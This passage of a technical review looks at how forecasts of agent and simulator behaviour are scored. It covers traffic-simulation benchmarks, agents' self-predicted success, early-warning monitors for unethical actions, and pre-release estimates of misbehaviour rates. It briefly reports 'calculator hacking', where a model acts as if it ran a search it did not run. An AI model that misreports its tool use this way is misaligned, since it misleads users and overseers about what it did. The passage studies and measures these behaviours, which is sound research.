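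The benchmark uses all the rollouts, unlike best-of-K. One model scored 11% better with 32 different rollouts than with 32 copies of its most likely rollout.

### Which dependence the total can detect

| Dependence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Whether two cars reach the same place at the same moment | Changes all three interaction features |
| Whether two distant cars speed up in the same rollout | None |
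| Whether a car is fast when it is close to another | Only through time to collision |
| How speed changes from one step to the next | Only through acceleration |
| Whether a car is fast for a whole rollout or for half of every rollout | Almost none |
| Whether moments off the road fall in a few rollouts or in many | Changes the share of rollouts that leave the road |
| Whether a car that has collided once collides again | None |

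A version of the shuffling check from the previous section shows how much of the score responds to dependence between agents. Suppose an evaluator builds a new scene by taking one car's path from rollout 1, another's from rollout 2, and so on. The motion and map features, which carry 55% of the weight, stay the same because they depend on one agent at a time. Only the interaction features, which carry the other 45%, can change.

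Those features test whether the agents' paths are compatible with each other. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a parked car whose position the simulator predicts perfectly. If another simulated car drives into it, the interaction score is low. But the features only cover dependence that affects distances and collisions. If the cars in a line are either all in a hurry or all not, a simulator can match each car's distribution of speeds but miss that the speeds are correlated, and the features won't detect the error if the gaps between the cars look normal.

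Leading simulators produce most of this dependence between agents through feedback. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) samples each agent's next half-second separately, given everything that has happened so far. When one car brakes, the braking becomes part of the shared history, so the car behind can brake in response half a second later. By the chain rule, the result is a joint forecast in which agents are independent only within each half-second.

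Each feature has its own histogram, so the histograms mostly miss dependence between features. A simulator could make drivers keep short distances at high speed and long distances at low speed, the reverse of what real drivers do, and the histograms of speed and distance might still be correct. Only time to collision, which combines the two, would reveal the error.

Pooling over time hides the order of events. A rollout with the recorded speeds in reverse order would get the same speed score as the recording. Acceleration would reveal some of the difference, since it depends on neighbouring steps, but its weight is only 0.05. Longer patterns are harder to detect. If a car drives at 10 metres per second in half the rollouts and at 20 in the other half, its speed histogram is the same as if it drove at each speed for half of every rollout. The accelerations differ only during the change of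 speed.

The two features with the largest weights do depend on whole trajectories. "Left the road at least once" is an episode event, like "at least one violation". But Cornelisse shows in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that these features do not measure how many events a trajectory contains. When Cornelisse took 32 copies of the recorded future and added one collision to each, the total score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single copy barely changed the score.

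### The score can favour a denial of risk

The exponential in step 4 makes the total improper. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over scenes would give a proper score for each feature, but the benchmark averages the probabilities themselves. In a scene with one scored agent, the collision score is the share of rollouts that match the recording on whether a collision happened. Averaging this score is equivalent to penalising the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which rewards forecasting zero risk whenever the true risk is below 50%.

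Suppose the ten-step example is true with clustered violations, and an evaluator scores "at least one violation" in this way. The clustered forecast has an expected score of 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, where higher is better. The independent forecast scores 0.59, so the measure detects the wrong dependence. But a forecast that no violation will ever happen scores 0.95 and beats the truth. (With several scored agents the bias is weaker if the evaluator averages their logarithms before taking the exponential.)

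Cornelisse's best-known experiment compares a policy that copies the recorded drivers exactly with one that copies them but never collides or leaves the road. The collision-free policy scored only 0.72 on 5,000 scenes, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) gives a score of 0.82 for the policy that copies the drivers exactly. Cornelisse concludes that the benchmark rewards simulators for reproducing human errors.

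The copy has an advantage that no simulator could have, because it is given in advance which drivers will go wrong in the recording. A simulator that produced collisions at the right rate, but could not predict which scenes contained them, would gain at most a small part of that advantage, and with one scored agent per scene would do worse than the faultless policy. The experiment shows how much the total depends on a few recorded events, many of which probably never happened. Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3%, although the data come from ordinary driving, and attributes most of them to labelling errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise put the real car against the edge of the road, so that a safer simulated driver scored much lower than one that left the road more often.

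### Current results and alternatives

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports eight leading results under the 2025 version, from 0.7814 to 0.7858, with the highest from its own model, SMART-R1. Waymo has changed the features and weights since 2023, so these totals are not comparable with that year's. In 2023, the best entry scored 0.645 and the recorded future itself scored only 0.722.

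The usable range of scores is also narrower than it looks. On scenes without recorded errors, Cornelisse measured scores of 0.454 for random driving and 0.820 for the recorded future. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traditional simulator with hand-written rules, scores 0.653 under the 2024 version.

The eight leaders differ by less than half a percentage point, so small changes decide the ranking. SMART-R1 was trained partly with the benchmark's own score as the reward. In the paper's tests on a sample of scenes, this stage and a further round of imitation training raised the total score from 0.7734 to 0.7746, while the average error of the closest rollout grew from 1.398 to 1.419 metres. Neither change is much evidence of whether the simulated traffic became more realistic.

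A model can also get a higher total while driving worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a model trained on 52 days of human driving with drivers that learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves. The imitation model had the highest total, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-taught drivers, but it collided more and completed fewer of its trips.

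Some researchers have therefore added other measures or replaced the score. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* ranks simulators mainly by the share of generated scenes that are physically plausible. This suits a developer who wants usable scenes, but it is a poor test of a forecast. Montali and colleagues had already rejected collision rates as a measure of realism because a simulator can avoid all collisions by leaving every car parked. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) keeps the Waymo score and adds rates of abnormal events among all moving agents, because the official evaluation covers only some of them.

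*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) evaluates longer simulations and also scores how many cars enter and leave the area. It found that a likelihood score wrongly gave the best scores to scenes that no car entered. It instead compares the simulated counts with the recorded ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This removes the reward for scenes that no car enters, but the recorded distribution comes from the whole validation set, so a simulator could match it while sending the extra cars into the wrong scenes.

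## Evidence from predicting whether an AI agent's run will succeed

In most research on predicting AI agents, the forecast is only the probability of one episode event, usually that the agent will complete its task. This is much less than a traffic simulator provides, and it requires only data from finished runs labeled as successes or failures.

The studies usually report two measures besides the Brier score. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, weighted by group size. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5. Always forecasting the agent's average success rate gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

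### Last, average or minimum confidence

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state a confidence between 0 and 1 with every action. They combined these into one number for the whole run by taking the last, the average or the minimum.

None of these is automatically a probability of success. Suppose each confidence is the correct probability that its step goes right. The chance that every step goes right can't exceed the smallest of them, so the minimum is an upper bound, although the paper calls it conservative. In the ten-step example the minimum is 95%. That is the true chance of a clean run if the violations cluster in the same runs, but if they are independent the true chance is only 60%. The average is the expected share of steps that go right, which is 95% in both cases. The last confidence forecasts the whole run only if the agent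 takes the question to be about the whole task, and it comes when the run is nearly over.

The team tested the summaries on 140 episodes of ALFWorld (the household game) and 140 of WebShop (a simulated online store). Their full method keeps past confidences in the agent's memory and makes the agent reconsider an action when its confidence is low. The last column of the table gives the Brier score for always forecasting the agent's success rate.

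| Agent and task | Success rate | ECE (last, average, minimum) | Brier score (last, average, minimum) | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, ALFWorld | 63.6% | 0.306, 0.286, 0.255 | 0.258, 0.272, 0.236 | 0.232 |
| Full method, ALFWorld | 74.3% | 0.174, 0.162, 0.093 | 0.218, 0.198, 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Standard agent, WebShop | 29.3% | 0.335, 0.342, 0.329 | 0.288, 0.305, 0.298 | 0.207 |
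| Full method, WebShop | 42.9% | 0.188, 0.215, 0.210 | 0.242, 0.236, 0.235 | 0.245 |

The standard agent's confidence does worse than the constant forecast in every case. On ALFWorld, however, its last confidence separates successes from failures very well (AUROC 0.913), so it does worse there only because its values are miscalibrated.

The full method's ECE is lower partly because the agent got better at the task. An overconfident agent that keeps reporting the same confidence becomes better calibrated if it succeeds more often. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose by 10.7 percentage points, while the ECE of the last confidence fell by 13.2. A variant that only keeps the confidences in memory is better evidence that the confidences themselves improved, because its success rate rose by 2.1 points while its ECE fell from 0.306 to 0.109.

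### Learning the conversion from past runs

With enough labelled runs, an evaluator can learn how to convert an agent's confidence into a probability of success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computes 48 features of a run from the probabilities that the language model gave to each token it wrote. These include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success. Because the features describe the finished run, the method estimates whether the agent succeeded, before anyone checks the outcome.

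The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the regression reduced the ECE from 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.031. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the regression mainly lowered the forecasts to match the agent's low success rate. Its Brier score was 0.090, which a constant forecast of 10% would match if one run in ten succeeded. A standard correction called temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.436, probably because in its usual form it can lower a high confidence towards 50% but not below. The gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more convincing because the AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706.

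The regression's ability to rank runs sometimes carried over to new tasks when the accuracy of its probabilities did not. A version trained on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, as good as a regression trained on the exam itself, but its ECE was 0.504. Training on seven datasets at once worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, that version had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA directly (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233), so the direct version had better probabilities overall.

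### Applying a predictor to a new agent

*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predictors that make testing cheaper by letting the evaluator stop a run once its outcome seems clear. Evaluators often want to judge an agent that has no labelled runs yet. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) examined whether such a predictor stays calibrated on an agent absent from its training data.

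Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each model, Cao trained a predictor on the other nine models' runs. After every step, the predictor estimates the probabilities of success and failure, and the run stops as soon as either reaches 95%.

On average, the stated probabilities were too high by 2 percentage points for success and 11 for failure. Correcting for each model's success rate reduced the error for failure to 4 points, but an evaluator of a new agent wouldn't know that rate. The error for success was much larger on gpt-5-mini's runs. The predictor stopped 235 of them and predicted success with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% succeeded.

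Part of such a gap could come from training a different predictor for each model. Cao therefore also left two models at a time out of the training data and applied one predictor to both. The median difference between the two models' errors was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, below the 5 points Cao had set in advance as the sign of a general problem. Whichever models were in the training data, success forecasts for gpt-5-mini remained about 14 points too high after the correction, and failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 about 11 points too high.

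A test on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not settle whether these errors come from the models. The predictor never reached the confidence needed to predict a success for gpt-5-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6 it predicted 45 failures, with an error of 6 points and a 95% interval from −11 to 26. That interval is compatible with both no error and the earlier error.

Both errors also persisted on SWE-bench Verified when Cao lowered the stopping threshold to 90%. But the audit covers only runs that the predictor stops. At the 95% threshold, 2,167 runs never reached the required confidence, so the predictor could be badly wrong about them without affecting the calibration result.

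### Calibration at each checkpoint

The choice of which runs to count also matters when an agent forecasts its own success at every step. Lin and colleagues, who gave the coin-toss counterexample to multiplying step confidences, had agents state at each step their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, with a limit of six steps per question. Two others played ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps.

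The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Early checkpoints | Late checkpoints | ECE, all checkpoints pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 | 0.650 |

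All four models were very overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. The pooled ECE hides this pattern. For Qwen2.5-32B, it averages large errors in opposite directions.

The drift can occur without the agent becoming more confident. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-32B gave an average success probability of 49% at step one and 45% at step six. But the success rate fell from 66% among all 300 runs to 13% among the 15 that reached step six. Most runs ended after exactly three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. In most of the runs still going at step six, the agent was stuck.

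The late overconfidence is still an error, because the agent can see how long it has been working and should lower its forecast accordingly. But steps one and six cover different sets of runs, probably on tasks of different difficulty, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent's judgement of any one task gets worse.

Pooling also gives long runs more weight, since a 50-step run supplies 50 checkpoints. Llama succeeded in 32% of its runs, but only 11% of its checkpoints came from successful runs. For Qwen2.5-32B, adjusting the forecasts to fit the pooled data lowered the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

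The worst ECE at any single step is hard to interpret, because small groups produce large gaps by chance. Qwen2.5-32B's worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value, but the typical ratio was 2.2 in simulations of a forecaster who was perfectly calibrated at every step. The average signed error, given in the table, needs far fewer runs and shows the direction of the drift.

### Comparing agents with a step counter

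Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a logistic regression that knows only the step number. On ALFWorld the step counter won easily.

| Forecast of success | Qwen3.5-9B: Brier score, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: Brier score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.300, 0.533 | 0.595, 0.293 |
| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.196, 0.549 | 0.098, 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.221, 0.732 | 0.109, 0.662 |
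| Step number only | 0.168, 0.755 | 0.089, 0.768 |

Llama's forecasts ranked checkpoints worse than chance, tending to give higher probabilities of success to those in failed runs than to those in successful ones. Recalibration can change the spacing between forecasts but not reverse their order, so the best it could do was move almost all of them to about 11%. The recalibrated forecasts had the lowest ECE in the comparison, below 0.001, even though they contained no information about which runs would fail.

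The step counter did less well on HotpotQA, where runs are short and similar in length. Its AUROC on Gemini's runs was 0.495. Gemini's own forecasts ranked the runs better but were much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, neither method was clearly better. Each deployment therefore needs its own test of whether the agent's forecasts add anything to the step count.

The baseline must not use a run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends. On HotpotQA, adding the final length improved the baseline's Brier score from 0.228 to 0.204, but only because runs that hit the step limit had usually failed.

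### How strongly errors go together

ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate the remaining route to the goal, so every step could be checked. A step counted as correct if it didn't make the route longer. If steps are treated as independent, multiplying their success rates gives Qwen3.5-9B a 49% chance of getting the first 20 all correct, but it did so in 62% of runs. For the first 50 steps, the same calculation gives 14%, about half the actual rate of 27%.

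Some of this dependence comes from differences in difficulty between games. To remove that effect, the team compared repeated attempts at the same game and measured the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct. The correlation was 0.035 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama, and only Qwen's 95% interval excluded zero. When attempts at different games were also compared, Qwen's correlation was 0.079. Stricter definitions of a correct step gave much stronger correlations within games. For example, when a correct step had to bring the agent closer to the goal, the correlations were 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama. An evaluator who reports how strongly an agent's errors cluster should therefore also define an error.

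In a separate test on chains of four unrelated questions, the model's errors were nearly uncorrelated. Multiplying its stated confidences still overestimated how often chains succeeded, mostly because the individual confidences were too high. In the one setting with a measurable correlation, this overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the error in the estimate as the correlation did.

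On ALFWorld, confidence in single steps was too low throughout, while the forecast of success was far too high late in the run. Good calibration on one question is therefore no evidence of good calibration on the other. Despite the low confidence in single steps overall, Qwen's stated confidence in the first wrong action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the remaining route, but only 10% ended in success. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents could often repair the damage but used up their steps doing so.

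### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether its own runs would succeed. The model attempted each task several times, and at every step it received a reward based on the Brier score of its stated probability of success. On ALFWorld, four versions of this training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

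Most of that improvement comes from learning that failure is common. Training lowered the model's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Successful runs are short, so they contained only 5.7% of all steps, and always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054. Over the first three steps, where 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained versions scored between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than the 0.161 a constant forecast would score.

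Hathidara then asked what the remaining skill consists of. A forecast can rank steps correctly because some tasks are easier, because one attempt is going better than another, or because the step number predicts the outcome. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the first explanation, and comparing them at the same step also removes the third. In the first three steps, the overall AUROC rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 after it. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, which is no clear gain. These same-task comparisons used 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

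The training mainly taught the model to recognise hard tasks sooner. In one test, the untrained model started every task with a forecast of 50%, while the trained versions could already rank tasks to some extent at their first step. On a second game, TextWorld, training did help the model compare attempts at the same task early in the run, but the gain disappeared over the full episode.

Recognising hard tasks lets a forecaster account for the dependence in a joint forecast that comes from differences between tasks, but it doesn't help predict how a mistake at step three, for example, changes the rest of the run.

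### From one event to the joint forecast

Checking a single event can show that a joint forecast is wrong, but it can't confirm the whole forecast. In the ten-step example, the chance of a clean run determines the probability of only one of the 1,024 trajectories.

Forecasts at every checkpoint reveal more. Let Sₖ be the chance that the run ends without a violation, given that the first k steps were clean. To finish clean from step k − 1, the agent must get through step k and then through the rest, so

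Sₖ₋₁ = (1 − λₖ) Sₖ

where λₖ is the hazard at step k. Correct forecasts at all checkpoints therefore determine every hazard, and with them the probability that the first violation happens at any given step.

The probabilities of a clean run at each checkpoint don't determine what happens after the first violation. If one run in twenty breaks a rule at step one and is clean afterwards, the chance of a clean run is 95% at the start and 100% after a clean first step. Those chances are the same in the clustered forecast, where bad runs break a rule at all ten steps. A forecaster could therefore give the right probability of a clean run at every checkpoint and still misjudge the expected number of violations by a factor of ten.

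Forecasts of task success say even less about violations, since an agent can break rules and still complete its task.

### Predicting a bad ending from a harmless start

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors can predict, from only the first part of a run, whether it will end in an unethical action. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical trajectories from five domains. The monitors tested include general language models, specialised safety models and methods that read a model's internal activity.

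The benchmark scores monitors with a version of F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of bad runs that get a warning. If a monitor gives only yes-or-no warnings, its calibration can't be checked.

A similar test in *HINTBench* (2026) suggests that early warning is hard. The best model's average F1 was 80 out of 100 on complete runs and 64 on partial ones, where it too often judged runs safe. Those partial runs included the first risky action, so recognising danger before any such action is probably even harder.

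Testing on equal numbers of bad and harmless runs also makes a monitor look better than it would in use. When half the runs are bad, a monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and 20% of harmless ones has an F1 of 80, and 80% of its warnings are right. If one run in a hundred is bad, only about 4% of its warnings are right.

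## Evidence from forecasting what a language model will do

A forecaster can correctly predict that an agent will complete its task and still not know what the agent will do along the way. A smaller group of studies forecasts the behaviour itself, and these differ in what they forecast and how they score the forecasts.

| Forecast | Usual score | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How often a behaviour occurs across many conversations | Log score of the rate, correlation across behaviours | Whether the cases fall in a few conversations or in many |
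| A property of one answer, such as whether a rerun would repeat it | Rank correlation | Probabilities that are all too high or all too low |
| A choice in a game | Share of variance explained | How choices depend on earlier rounds |
| A distribution over sequences of actions | Divergence estimated from likelihoods | The size of the error |

Only the last row concerns joint forecasts.

### Rates of misbehaviour

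To estimate how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI has it continue old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. The share of responses that show a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

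If the forecast rate is p and K of N real responses have the fault, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

This is the average log score of the forecast p over the N responses, so it is a proper scoring rule for the rate. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay at the previous model's level. They scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). They did help when rates changed, coming closer than that assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate moved by at least a factor of 1.5. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

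Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale and over three releases. But some of these faults are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecaster who knows which faults are common will get a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

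Even perfectly accurate rate forecasts would leave the joint forecast untested. Each simulated conversation contains only one new response, so the new model never has to react to its own earlier turns. A rate of 35 faults per 100,000 responses could also come from 35 conversations with one fault each or from three or four with about ten each. In preliminary experiments, the team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but it was estimating rates, which don't measure how faults cluster within conversations.

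Using conversations from GPT-5.4's predecessor only slightly distorted the rates. When the team compared GPT-5.4's responses to those conversations with its responses to its own conversations, the rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product.

A separate experiment on coding agents comes closer to testing whole stretches of behaviour. It used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions of a run's final turn and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other aids, the judge wrongly picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. This tests calibration with one particular judge, since a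 forecast is calibrated if nobody can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecast.

It is a weak check, though. The real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so a judge who can't tell them apart may be missing differences between the two models. A judge will also rarely notice when the simulator leaves out rare events. If violations cluster as in the ten-step example, even a perfect judge would be wrong 47.5% of the time when the simulator never breaks a rule, because 95% of real runs have no violations either.

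### Right order, wrong probabilities

Levy and colleagues trained a model to read one run of a reasoning model and forecast its behavior on related runs. To get labels, they ran the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with a part removed. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model, the forecaster's rank correlation with the labels was 0.74 for repeating an answer and 0.65 for the effect of removing part of the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same runs without this training, reached at most 0.27 on the first measure and 0.52 on the second.

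The reasoning text helped the forecaster. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the rank correlation on repeated answers fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when the forecaster had only the prompt and the answer.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't show that they are calibrated. Suppose three answers have a 20%, 60% and 100% chance of recurring, and a forecaster says 10%, 30% and 50%. The rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation, which Levy and colleagues also report, is 1 as well, because halving every forecast doesn't change it. Yet an operator who used these forecasts to pick out answers with less than a 40% chance of recurring for human review would send two answers, when only one is below that threshold.

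The same data would support a proper score. Each label is noisy, because if an answer recurs half the time, the share of nine other runs that repeat it has a standard error of 17 percentage points. But the noise averages to zero, so the expected squared distance between forecast and label is still smallest when the forecast equals the true probability.

The order may not carry over to new material either. A forecaster trained on two of the datasets had a rank correlation of 0.005 for repeated answers on the third, a set of artificial logic problems. Training it on those problems for up to 600 steps raised the correlation to 0.44.

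*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, presented at ICML 2026) tests a method for forecasting models' choices in games of cooperation and competition. The study analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Given a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios, the method predicted that model's behaviour in other scenarios with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70.

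R² is the share of variation that a forecast explains, and whether it tests calibration depends on the formula. One formula divides the forecast's squared error by the squared error of always forecasting the average, then subtracts the result from 1. This gives the halved forecasts above an R² of −0.09, which is worse than always forecasting the average. The other formula squares the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which gives the same forecasts a perfect R² of 1.

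Cuhel and colleagues also found that some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so a forecaster fitted to one family may predict another poorly. In repeated games, the models differed markedly in how they forgave or exploited the other player. A forecast can therefore match the overall rate of cooperation and still be wrong about the chance of, for example, a long run of retaliation.

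### Agent Behavior Maps

Fujikawa and colleagues compare agents by their distributions over whole trajectories. If one agent's action probabilities are used to forecast another agent, the divergence between their distributions is the amount by which the forecast's expected log score exceeds the best possible one, though Fujikawa and colleagues don't present their comparison as forecasting.

The map, their shortcut for estimating this divergence, works as follows:

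1. Each model reads the history at every step of one shared pool of recorded runs, and the evaluator notes the log-probability it gives to the recorded action.
2. The evaluator subtracts the model's own average from its log-probabilities.
3. The distance between two models' lists gives an estimate of the divergence between them.

A new model can thus be placed on the map without ever acting in the environment.

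Let dₜ be the logarithm of the ratio of two agents' probabilities for the action at step t. When two distributions are almost identical, their divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. The paper has two versions of this:

step estimate = ½ E ∑ₜ (dₜ − d̄)²

trajectory estimate = ½ Var(∑ₜ dₜ)

Here d̄ is the average log-ratio per step, and the averages run over the shared pool. The second version adds up the log-ratios before squaring, so it includes products of log-ratios from different steps. Its error bound is therefore larger than the first version's by a factor that grows with the length of the run.

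The table compares both with the divergences that the team measured directly for eight models, on 988 ALFWorld tasks.

| Over 28 pairs of models | Step estimate | Trajectory estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured divergence | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Median overestimate | 7.5 times | 74 times |

By rank correlation the two estimates are almost equally good, although one is typically ten times as far off as the other.

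The error bounds are useful only for agents that behave almost alike. Suppose one agent takes a certain action 10% of the time and another takes it one time in a million. The divergence at that step, averaged over both directions, is 0.58 nats. The step estimate, computed from an equal mixture of both agents' runs, is 3.2 nats, 5.5 times as large, because it squares the log-ratio of 11.5, which is not squared in the divergence.

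The factor differs from pair to pair and 7.5 is only its median, so dividing every estimate by 7.5 would not fix this. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore use the distances only to order the pairs, and write that the map shows "who is similar to whom, not by how much". This order is enough to choose which of two models is the better stand-in for a third, but not to decide whether the stand-in is good enough to forecast a risk.

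Another reason the distance cannot replace a score is that the second step subtracts an average that, on an agent's real runs, equals the negative log score per action.

The map contains information about behaviour. With 100 models, predictions from a model's neighbours on the map had a correlation of 0.88 with its success rate in ALFWorld, compared with 0.63 for predictions from its size. Neighbours also took similar sequences of actions, but this similarity faded out at around the 30th neighbour. On MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks, predictions from neighbours were much worse than predictions from size (0.28 compared with 0.64).

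### Scoring a predictor and scoring behaviour

Researchers can use a log-likelihood to compare predictors on the same behaviour, or to compare behaviours under the same predictor. The log score is proper only for comparing predictors. When used to compare behaviours, it gives higher scores to the more predictable ones.

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, trained a small neural network for each of 25 psychological tasks to predict people's next choice from their earlier ones, then tested it on people whose data had not been used in training. Eighteen of the tasks involved choices between options and had a simpler statistical model for comparison. The network had a lower log loss than that model on 17 of them.

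They then froze the networks and used them to measure how human-like the choices of AI agents were. The measure is the average log-probability that the network gives to the agent's choices. Its expected value, with the sign reversed, is

H(agent) + KL(agent ‖ network)

where H is the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and KL is their divergence from the network's probabilities. An agent can therefore improve its result either by acting more like people or by acting more predictably.

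In the ten-step example, the forecast gives each step an independent 5% risk of a violation. Its average loss is 1.985 nats per episode for an agent that behaves exactly as forecast, but only 0.513 nats for an agent that never breaks a rule, even though the forecast is wrong about that agent.

The same thing happened in the N-back task, where participants judge whether a letter matches the one shown N positions earlier. Always answering "non-match" has a negative log-likelihood of 0.249 nats per choice under the network, compared with 0.458 for real people's answers. Yet that strategy has no skill, because its accuracy averaged over matches and non-matches is 50%.

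This affected the study's main comparison, between agents with and without a memory of earlier rounds. Memory raised the average log-likelihood by 0.168 nats per decision. For the two models whose action probabilities were available, lower entropy accounted for 76–95% of the gain under three of the four kinds of memory. Under the fourth, which retrieves only the most relevant records, the agents moved further from the human policy.

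Cao, Xie and colleagues also compared replay, where the agent proposes each choice but the record follows a fixed path, with free running, where the agent's choices take effect. In replay, the agents proposed a different choice from the fixed one 43–53% of the time, so they were mostly reacting to histories they would not have produced. The best kind of memory differed between replay and free running in four of eight combinations of task and model.

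In a task with two successive choices of door, GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory had a better average log-likelihood than people do, but whole runs revealed a difference that this average hid. The model repeated its first-door choice from one round to the next 95.8% of the time. In 10,000 experiments simulated with the human network, the share of repeated choices averaged 49.5%, and it fell between 39.0% and 62.6% in 95% of them. This comparison is a pre-rank check, with the share of repeated choices as the pre-rank.

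### Drift in a model's own output

When a forecaster generates a rollout, it predicts each step from its own earlier outputs instead of the recorded history, so small errors can grow. Because the log score is strictly proper, a forecaster with the best possible score produces the right rollouts, but a nearly perfect score is a much weaker guarantee.

Suppose an agent never takes a certain senseless action, but a forecaster gives it a 1% chance at each step. On real runs, this adds only 0.01 nats per step to the forecaster's log loss. But 63% of the forecaster's 100-step rollouts will contain the action. Its predictions after that action may be nonsense, because no real run can be used to check them.

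If a forecaster's log score is worse than the best possible by ε nats per step, the divergence over T steps is Tε. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in the probability of any episode event to

√(Tε/2)

For 100 steps at 0.01 nats this is 0.71, so the bound allows an error about as large as the one in the example.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found such drift in the language models of the time. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own output. The three other models they tested also became less certain on their own output. They also proved that, in the worst case, a model with a small error per word can still generate text whose long-run properties are far from those of human text.

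The comparison has since become known as *entropy calibration*. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own output equals its log loss on real data:

E[−log p(Ŷ)] = E[−log p(Y)]

where Ŷ is text sampled from the model and Y is real text. This is the condition that the entropy test checks when it uses the log score, so it has the same blind spot: the independent forecast is perfectly entropy calibrated even if violations cluster.

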